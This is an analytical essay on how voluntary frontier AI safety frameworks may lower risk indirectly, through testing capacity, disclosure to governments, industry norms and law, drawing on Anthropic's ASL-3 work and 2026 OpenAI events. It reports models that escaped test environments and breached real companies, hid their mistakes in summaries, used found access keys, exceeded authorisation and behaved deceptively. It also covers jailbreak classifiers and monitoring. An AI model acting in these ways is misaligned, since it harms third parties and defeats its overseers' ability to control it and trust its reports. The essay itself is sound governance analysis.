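# Indirect routes by which voluntary AI safety frameworks might lower risk

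## What are the indirect routes from a voluntary framework to lower risk?

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic (2023) published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write such documents. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

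No law required companies to write the first frameworks. A framework can lower risk directly if the company does what it promised. Advocates hoped that frameworks would also influence rival companies, officials and eventually legislation, but those effects are harder to see.

### What a framework contains

Frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, which Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, define as those that could kill 10,000 people or cost society $100 billion, though they acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. They divide a typical framework into four parts. The company identifies how a model could cause a catastrophe, describes how it will test for the relevant abilities, states which safeguards it will apply at each level of ability, and says who inside the company will ensure this happens. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier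 Model Forum, an industry body whose members include developers with their own frameworks, gives nearly the same list but treats the thresholds as a separate part.

Some actual frameworks omit elements that appear on the lists. All twelve companies in METR's count describe safeguards for released models and some arrangement for accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

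Most frameworks center on a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place". Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, gives an example for chemical and biological weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the company must release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. Restricting release is not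 enough, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

Suppose a model crosses that line and the company adds a filter that blocks the dangerous advice. Fewer people can get the advice, so risk falls. This is the direct route. It involves only one company, which applies its own threshold and filter to its own model, and it works only to the extent that the company follows through on its commitment and the filter blocks what it should.

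A voluntary framework can lower risk indirectly by first causing some other change. The company may get better at testing, officials may learn from the framework, a rival may copy the practice, or a legislature may copy the text into law. These changes can reduce risk even if the original company never has to activate a safeguard or later abandons the policy.

One action can have both direct and indirect effects. If a company hires biologists to check a model against the threshold, their work has a direct effect when the result triggers the filter. It can also have an indirect effect if the biologists spot a danger the framework doesn't list, or move to a government institute and bring their methods with them.

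### Four chains

Each indirect route lowers risk only if every step in it works. If a route has four steps, and each has a 0.7 probability of working given that the earlier ones did, all four will work about a quarter of the time. It therefore helps to list the steps separately.

A voluntary framework can lower risk by improving a company's ability to test its models. Once a company has publicly named a level of danger, it needs a way to tell how close its model is, so it hires people and builds evaluations. Karnofsky describes the options for testing in biology. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, and compare them with a control group that lacked it. Nobody could run that experiment, so testers use laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, questions drawn from transcripts of human experts coaching novices, or, most often, plain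 tests of knowledge. These substitutes are cheaper but less informative. A team that has worked through these options should be able to detect a dangerous ability that it would otherwise have missed, but this lowers risk only if somebody with authority acts on the finding.

A framework might also lower risk through an information route, in which a company's test results lead a government to act. The company first has to disclose what it found, either publicly or privately to a government. Officials have to read the account and believe it, even though it comes from an interested party, and it has to contain something they would not have learned from their own testing institutes or the press. They then have to act on it, for example by writing a rule or preparing for an attack. Even the written guidance on disclosure is weak. The Frontier Model Forum advises firms only to consider committing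 to share information about their evaluations, as appropriate, and warns that publication can create hazards or spoil the tests.

The norms route is usually called a race to the top, in which companies compete to match or exceed one another's safety practices. One company publishes a framework, and others publish their own under pressure from staff, customers or the press. For this to lower risk, the companies must also change their conduct, and the change must reach companies that would otherwise have been more careless. Karnofsky gives a version that depends less on reputation. If companies may release powerful models only with strong safeguards, then a company with better safeguards can release sooner, so developers compete to build them. This version requires if-then promises that bind companies, while the reputational version requires only an audience that can tell a good framework from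 a poor one.

The last route is for voluntary frameworks to serve as a template for law. Companies try to follow their own frameworks and learn which provisions work. Legislators then turn those provisions into law, which a regulator enforces and which also binds companies that would never have volunteered. Karnofsky offered a rough timetable for this in September 2024. For one or two years, more organisations would publish if-then commitments while those that already had them learned what was practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, and once the practices were mature enough for standards, perhaps in two years or so, legislators could base regulation on them. He has also argued that this is a politically easier path, because companies would already be doing what the law required or would have said publicly that safety depends on it. He hoped that legislators would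 treat the companies' practices as a floor if the political will for regulation was strong, but if it was weak, the voluntary practices might be the best that anyone would get.

### Where the chains meet

These routes are hard to separate in practice because all four can lead to the same law. Better testing gives a company more to tell governments, and informed governments are more likely to legislate. Legislating is also easier once most of the industry has the same kind of policy and drafters have an existing text to work from. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish documents much like the ones that companies had been writing. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act asks its signatories for much the same, though it is voluntary guidance and not itself a law.

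That makes it easy to miscount the benefits. Suppose a law lowers some risk by ten units, and it passed only because officials had seen worrying test results, most large developers already had frameworks, and the drafters had a text to copy. If the law would have failed without any one of these, an analyst who studies each route separately will credit each with ten units, for a total of thirty. If any one of the three would have been enough to pass the law, the same method will credit each route with zero, because removing one changes nothing. To avoid both errors, an analyst has to estimate the law's effect once, then estimate how much of it the frameworks explain taken together.

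The causal chains also contain feedback loops. Once a law requires testing, companies hire testers to comply with it, so the law causes part of the later growth in testing ability.

### What the founders said they wanted

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by METR (then called ARC Evals), defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR thought the idea could win support both from people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and from people who thought it too early to worry, because the restrictions would apply only if tests found a danger. It also expected that writing a policy would help a company set priorities, since the company would have to work out which tests are most crucial and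 which protections it must improve first in order to say which abilities it cannot yet handle.

METR's longer-term argument was that practice with voluntary frameworks would eventually give regulators field-tested procedures to start from and experienced people to hire. Rules based on evaluations would involve a huge number of details, such as which tests to run, how often, and what protection each ability calls for. Developers could try out answers and revise them quickly, and third parties would compare and criticise the policies. METR did not expect regulators simply to copy these procedures, because outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

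METR also stated plainly that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk. In October 2023 it edited the page after readers worried that the text would seem to present these policies as a good substitute for regulation. METR had a stake in the policies because it was advising parties on them and does the kind of testing the policies call for.

Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has since summed up the original aims as three goals. The first is a forcing function, a public goal that makes a company do work it would otherwise postpone. A developer that has called a model unsafe without a certain safeguard will try hard to have that safeguard ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. The second is a testbed for practices that can feed into policy. The third is common knowledge about risk. Under a framework, testers should have to connect a model's scores to specific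 accounts of how harm would occur, so that people inside and outside the companies can agree on whether models are becoming dangerous. He argues that none of this requires an ironclad promise, and that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of its 2026 policy, so he is describing a project in which he has a large part.

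In February 2026, Anthropic published a four-item list as a rough description of the "theory of change" behind its first policy (Anthropic, 2026).

1. An internal forcing function. The policy would compel Anthropic to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and would make their importance clear across a large and growing staff.
2. A race to the top. Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might in time become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws.
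3. More consensus about risks. When a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act as well.
4. Looking to the future. Some later safeguards, such as robust protection against misuse by state-level attackers, would probably be beyond any single company. Anthropic hoped that by then the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help to put those safeguards in place.

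The lists partly overlap with the four chains. Anthropic puts norms and law into one item, with law as the last step of the race. Both lists describe the forcing function mainly in terms of safeguards. This makes it close to the direct route, because the company builds the filter sooner to keep its promise and then applies it to its own model. The idea that a threshold gives testers a clear target is more explicit in METR's page and in Karnofsky's Carnegie article.

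The founders' emphasis also changed. In 2023 the indirect aims were a supporting argument, and by 2026 they were the main one. METR's 2023 page presents halting as central. If the tests were accurate enough, METR expected development to stop where they revealed dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's own policy. METR already made the testbed argument then, and Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and that this had motivated it to publish. Pausing is not among the four mechanisms listed in 2026, which were published together with a revision that moved away from the commitment to pause.

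### Why the distinction matters for judging a framework

Karnofsky and METR both held that voluntary commitments alone would not keep risk low. If they are right, much of the case for frameworks must rest on their indirect effects, which anyone who assesses only the commitments will miss.

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, have a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to guide the graders. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company adhered to it, three concern whether the company is likely to adhere, and two concern whether outsiders can check. One indicator is called "causal pathways", but it refers to the pathways from the framework's own threat models, thresholds and evaluations to an acceptable level of risk.

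None of the 21 indicators measures an indirect effect, though some come close. Graders consider whether the company has competent staff, but only as a sign that it can carry out its commitments. They also consider how clearly the company explains itself, but only because outsiders need to be able to assess those commitments. The paper mentions the race to the top and future regulation as reasons for grading frameworks, but a framework's grade doesn't depend on whether it influences rivals or leads to a good law.

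Leaving influence out of the rubric is defensible. Graders can read a framework and interview the people who run it, whereas its influence on a parliament may take years to appear. If the rubric rewarded influence, companies would also have a reason to claim it. Alaga and colleagues say that their criteria are probably not exhaustive. Their grades measure whether a framework would work as written, so someone who wants to know whether the frameworks have made the world safer needs further evidence.

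That evidence has to cover what would have happened without the framework. Suppose a company publishes a framework in January and by December has hired ten people to test its models for biological and cyber risks. If the company had already budgeted for ten, because its models were growing stronger and customers had begun to ask questions, the framework added none. If it would have hired six, the framework added four. If it would have hired the same ten a year later, the framework started the testing a year earlier, and the value of that depends on what the models could do in that year.

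Companies already apply this reasoning to their models. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, as METR quotes it, depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. A framework's effect should likewise be measured against what companies would have done without it, and they would have done some testing anyway. METR's *Featured Research* lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, done in partnership with the developers and dated 17 March 2023, six months before the first framework. According to METR's September 2023 page, several companies had also committed by then, in a White House announcement, to test their systems for the ability to copy themselves.

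## Do frameworks build the ability to test models for danger?

To test for a capability threshold, a company has to describe how a person might use the model to do harm (a threat model), design tests based on that description, and run them often enough to catch a change. It also needs an officer with the authority to delay a launch and a way for staff to report bad news to that officer. People who have done this for one model can do it for the next, so the ability could remain after the company's promises end.

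### What a testing programme involves

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes what the company had set up eight months after it published its first policy. Staff tested models for cyber abilities, the ability to act autonomously, and knowledge that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested any new model trained with four times the computing power of the last one tested, and they re-tested the most capable model every three months because fine-tuning can add abilities after the main training. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. A separate team looked for flaws in the tests. It said testers might not have drawn out everything Claude 3 Opus could do, and Anthropic passed this concern to its board and summarised it for the US Department of Commerce.

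The testers also learned what each kind of test requires and what it is good for. Trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine need enough participants, a good expert baseline and careful statistics. Automated tasks work well for testing autonomy, but somebody has to build a realistic, secure virtual environment. Experts who probe the model freely can find things nobody thought to test for, but another team may not be able to reproduce what they did. None of this knowledge is tied to a particular model, so it should last.

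A published schedule also helps a company notice its own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, without which a test can understate what a model can do. The tests in one field had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track gaps in its testing technique, but it dealt with some of the weaknesses by loosening its own requirements. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and rewrote the policy to acknowledge that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence. There is a case for the longer interval, since Anthropic says the three extra days produced better tests.

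### Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3

The best-documented case is Anthropic's move to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Each level is a set of safeguards. The company ran all its models under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

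According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether they would be required. Testers had placed the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safely below the threshold, but they had seen some improvement on tasks that stood in for weapons work and expected a later model to come close. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of those tasks, and some of the outside experts who probed it said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In this case, test results changed a decision and came early enough for engineers to act on them.

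The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that would help someone make a biological weapon. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's refusals. Anthropic defines the worst of these as the ones that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

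According to Karnofsky, this work involved many parts of the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the products, keep them cheap to run and update the products as the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided which customers to exempt. Partners who offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people whose help was needed had other work to do and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments, and it was harder for any of them to neglect the goal because it was public and the leadership supported it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of resistance to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy, but he is much less certain that the result justified the effort.

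Most of this concerns the ability to install safeguards, which a company could have without being good at testing its models for danger. But the preparation added some testing. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the classifiers for a reward before launch, and continued the scheme afterwards. It also uses slower monitoring systems to look for jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed. The outside attackers and Anthropic's own testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company says it identified fixes. These tests measure how well a filter works, but not whether the model behind it could help somebody build a weapon, which is harder to determine.

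Writing about the safeguards also turned out to be useful. Karnofsky worked on a report to show Anthropic's board and the public why the company believed it met the ASL-3 standard. He says that gathering information from all over the company gave the report's writers a much better idea of where the defences were weakest and which parts of the safety argument mattered most. Later, when somebody proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Anthropic now treats the report as a forerunner of its risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Pressure from having to explain changes takes little effort to create, but it works only while staff expect another update and expect somebody to read it.

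Karnofsky is most ambivalent about security. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to protect its model weights against most attackers, and the company introduced more than 100 new controls. One limits how fast data can leave the secure computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives defenders a chance to notice. Anthropic says that building this control made staff find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved their ability to detect intrusions.

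Karnofsky thinks the policy led to more hiring and more ambition in security, which he considers good. But he worries that its focus on model weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about the goal, because some believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

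The share of Anthropic's staff working in security also appears to have fallen, which is not what one would expect if the policy were steadily drawing people into that work. In May 2024 Anthropic said that about 8 percent of its employees worked in areas related to security, and that it expected the share to grow. A year later it put the share at 5.2 percent, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the ASL-3 standard anticipated. The number of people may well have risen, since the company was growing, and the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

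Karnofsky saw much of this firsthand, so his account is valuable, but he also led the 2026 revision and has a stake in how the old policy is judged. Praising the old policy as a forcing function supports the new version, which relies on public goals for the same purpose, and criticizing the old policy supports the decision to replace it. His account would be more convincing if someone with no stake in either version had interviewed the engineers.

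### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

No comparable inside account has come out of OpenAI. The public evidence is mostly about its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, the two sides agree that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cyber. OpenAI says the leaders of this work all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

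Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change, so the testing skills may well have survived. But OpenAI may be less able to assess a model's risks as a whole, since no single team now does so. People had also been moving between companies and posts. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, says that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had arrived from Anthropic only in February and would now focus on AI systems that improve themselves. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had recently left. If testing ability depends on a few people, a reorganisation can disperse it even after a framework has helped to build it.

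There is even less public evidence about Google DeepMind. It adopted a framework similar to Anthropic's, but it is unclear whether it hired or trained anyone as a result. The case for organisational change therefore depends largely on evidence from Anthropic, which has more reason than most companies to want such frameworks to succeed.

### What would have happened anyway?

Some of this work would have happened without any framework, since METR's first evaluations and the companies' promises to the White House both came before the September 2023 policy. The security work had also begun by then. One of the ASL-3 controls requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the model weights, and Anthropic refers readers to a July 2023 post for more on it. Many of the other controls are ordinary practice at security-conscious firms.

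After 2023, several pressures besides frameworks also encouraged companies to test and secure their models. Models became more capable, which gave testers more to worry about. Governments set up institutes that tested models. Business customers commonly ask suppliers for security certificates, and Anthropic lists four. Laws then began to require frameworks. Anthropic activated ASL-3 before California enacted SB 53, so the statute was not a direct cause, although companies sometimes prepare for laws they expect.

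The scope of the work helps separate these causes. The ASL-3 classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons, and the most unusual security control protected only things as large as model weights. Both match the policy's text closely. A company trying mainly to please customers would probably have chosen differently, since the classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Karnofsky's complaint that the policy drew attention away from broader security also suggests that the policy influenced priorities.

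The effect of stronger models is harder to separate from the effect of the policy. Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have reached the same conclusion from their own test results. If they reached it on their own, Anthropic might also have built its classifier eventually without a policy, and the policy would have made it arrive sooner and perhaps work better. That seems the safest reading of the ASL-3 case. The claim about testing itself has to be weaker, because Anthropic's testers would have had work to do without the policy, although it gave them a schedule, a target and an audience.

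### The gap between "not safe" and "dangerous"

More testing does not always give a clear answer, and biology has been the main example. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the quick, easy-to-run biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, because someone who knows the answers may still fail in the lab.

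Some invented numbers show why the tests became less useful as models improved. Suppose that before testing there is a 20 percent chance that a model could really help a novice make a weapon. A model that could do so passes a knowledge test 99 percent of the time, while one that could not still passes 60 percent of the time, because its training data included the same textbooks. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.6 percent, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 29 percent. The test is therefore useful mainly for ruling out danger in weak models, and testers learn almost nothing from it once every new model passes.

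Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In February 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The same difficulty affects other thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds was for a model that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on a yes-or-no judgement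 about whether a model had reached the threshold.

Kasirzadeh (2024), an independent critic, anticipated much of this in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. She assessed Anthropic's first policy as a measuring instrument and doubted both that its levels track real catastrophic risk and that different assessors would assign a model to the same level. Test results depend heavily on how inventive the testers are, and nobody can try every possible misuse. Testers who look at each model alone will also miss dangers that arise when somebody combines several models. Her main worry was the false negative, in which a developer places a dangerous model at too low a level and then releases it with too little protection.

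This ambiguity weakens the indirect route because the founders had hoped test results would persuade other companies and governments, and uncertain results were not enough to do that. Anthropic could still act on them internally, where it was free to choose caution.

### The price of a positive result

An unclear test leaves room for judgement, and the people exercising it work for the company that will bear the burden. Karnofsky describes this situation at Anthropic, where two of the old policy's higher thresholds concerned models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research. People understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect such models' weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing development or slowing it so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought it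 reasonably likely that their models would cross such thresholds within two years.

Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked these abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, though outsiders cannot easily check this. His admission of pressure deserves some weight because it does not reflect well on his employer.

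The ASL-3 decision looks like a counterexample, because the company accepted stronger safeguards without proof that it needed them. This may be because the safeguards were not very burdensome. Anthropic says that it could introduce ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and the classifiers added only a moderate amount of computing. It is easier for a company to add a filter as a precaution than to pause. This suggests that a framework will produce the most honest test results for thresholds whose consequences the company can easily accept, which are probably not the thresholds that matter most.

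Karnofsky's remedy is to separate the finding from the penalty. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic writes risk reports that describe how much risk there is, and no conclusion automatically forces it to stop. He expects this to make honesty easier. It probably will, but the penalty was also part of the reason to prepare. By his own account, the people who built the ASL-3 defences were trying to meet a requirement. He replies that their motivation was mostly the public goal and the embarrassment of missing it, and he concedes that it is an open question whether the new goals will work as well.

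Companies can also protect tests from people who want a particular result by setting thresholds in advance or involving outside reviewers. In 2024 Anthropic tried to define intolerable results beforehand so that pressure to release a product could not change the definition. It recognised that such thresholds would be somewhat crude, and models have since passed many of the simple tests without settling whether they are dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced outside review of its risk reports. It said that none of its current models required such review, though it was running pilots. Since that April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Until these reviews are routine, readers must mostly rely on the company's own account of how it interpreted its tests.

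### Tests that reached real systems

Events in 2026 showed that companies could also run dangerous-capability tests badly. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cyber evaluation, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. The breaches affected three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

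These incidents show that the evaluations were demanding enough to bring out abilities that mattered in the real world, which a set of questions could never have done. But such evaluations are themselves hazardous, particularly when testers lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 reflections that tests of autonomous models need secure infrastructure, isolated machines and human review wherever the open internet is involved, yet two years later its models still got out. If frameworks lead companies to run more such tests, they also create more chances for an accident, and an estimate of how much frameworks reduce risk has to subtract this added risk.

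OpenAI improved its testing quickly after a public failure, adding controls that it had not developed in two and a half years of having a framework. It paused some of the work in which models could run code or use the internet, then introduced stricter isolation and continuous security testing. It also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements. The company also acknowledged that its earlier safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

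However, the framework did play a part in OpenAI's next decision. Internal evaluations indicated that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing, might reach the framework's "critical" threshold for cyber ability. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. OpenAI says its wider changes were not only a response to the Hugging Face breach. That accident and the threshold warning both gave OpenAI reason to tighten security within a few weeks, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

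The new controls were incomplete. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped the training run and temporarily halted similar work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. That month OpenAI also disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes models that altered their working summaries to hide mistakes, one that used, without permission, access keys it had found online, and agents that shared files through a public website although their task allowed only local ones. OpenAI called its earlier disclosures ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. Under its new procedure any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask for publication, and technical staff decide. The company warns that these cases do not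 show how often its models misbehave. To judge whether testing was becoming safer, outsiders would need to know how many runs had gone smoothly.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest public case of a company's internal tests stopping a product. Most of what is known comes from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify, according to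 The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model had improved in one commercially important way, as it was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

Someone with authority evidently acted on a bad test result, which is the last step in the testing process. This happened two months after the reported breakup of the Preparedness team, so a company may not need one central team to act on such a result.

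It is much less clear that the framework deserves the credit. In these reports, Jain refers to a bar for safety and alignment, and nobody mentions a capability threshold. The faults were in the model's behavior, whereas thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to hold back, because few customers want an agent that misreports its work, and the company had spent the summer explaining why its agents had broken into other people's systems. At most, the framework may have helped build the habits and staff that produced the tests.

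Anthropic may have had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release publicly. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside reader's notes on the model's documentation, Anthropic based that decision on a separate judgement about cyber risks, not on its policy's requirements. It had been testing for cyber abilities under the policy since at least 2024. If the notes are right, this would be an example of the indirect route, in which tests that a framework encouraged inform a decision that it did not require. Neither decision removes the risk inside the company, though. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and keep refining the underlying model, so its staff will still be working with it.

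## Do frameworks tell governments what they would not otherwise know?

A test result can change what a government does only if officials learn of it. They can now read what companies publish, test models themselves, or receive legally required confidential reports. Frameworks account for only part of what officials learn in these ways. Most of what they learn beyond the published documents comes from laws or from agreements that governments negotiated with developers. They would probably have learned much of it even if no company had written a framework.

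### What each channel carries

A published framework tells officials which dangers a company tests for and how it plans to respond. To learn how dangerous the company judges a particular model to be, they need a risk report or a document like the one Anthropic wrote about its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports also cover models that it uses only internally. These documents are public, so foreign governments and small agencies that have no relationship with the company can read them. But the company chooses which facts to include, and it usually publishes them after it has made its decision.

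Access to a model lets officials learn about it directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models, often before release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no company knows.

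These agreements are separate from the frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing partnerships with the center since 2024 and renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A framework could plausibly make government testing easier, since a company that already tests for cyber abilities has results to compare and staff who can talk to the government's testers. This effect would be hard to measure.

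In one case a framework clearly did inform a government, when Anthropic told the US Department of Commerce that its own team had doubts about the Claude 3 Opus tests. An official who had seen only the test scores would have had less reason to doubt them. It is unclear what the department did with the warning.

Governments can also learn about some models without the developer's help. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter from a House Democrat to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026). Moonshot makes the model's weights available, so the testers did not depend on what the company chose to reveal.

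| Channel | What officials receive | When | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and risk reports | A company's thresholds and its view of its own models | On the company's schedule | Frameworks, and now also laws |
| Testing by AISI and CAISI | Results that officials can produce themselves | Often before release | Voluntary agreements with governments |
| US arrangement under the 2026 order | Early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | An executive order, with voluntary participation |
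| California risk summaries | A company's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | SB 53 |
| California incident reports | Notice of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | SB 53 |
| Documents for the EU's AI Office | Frameworks, model reports and answers to questions | Around a model's release, and on request | The AI Act and its Code of Practice |

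### The reporting duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and to give the state information that the public does not see. According to Sidley, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Internal use matters because a company may work with a model for months before releasing it. A model that can write code and use the internet could do damage during that time, and a government that tests models only shortly before release would be too late to prevent it.

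The law also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than the frameworks literature often does. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, at most a hundredth of the cutoff that Alaga and colleagues used. A company that followed their definition could leave out a danger that meets California's threshold.

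A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to ObjectSecurity, a security vendor. National Law Review lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls. The last kind counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, according to another National Law Review article.

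Many worrying events would fall outside this list. An agent that breaks into another company's database and hurts nobody might not trigger a report unless it also deceives its developer. The reporting deadline also runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report.

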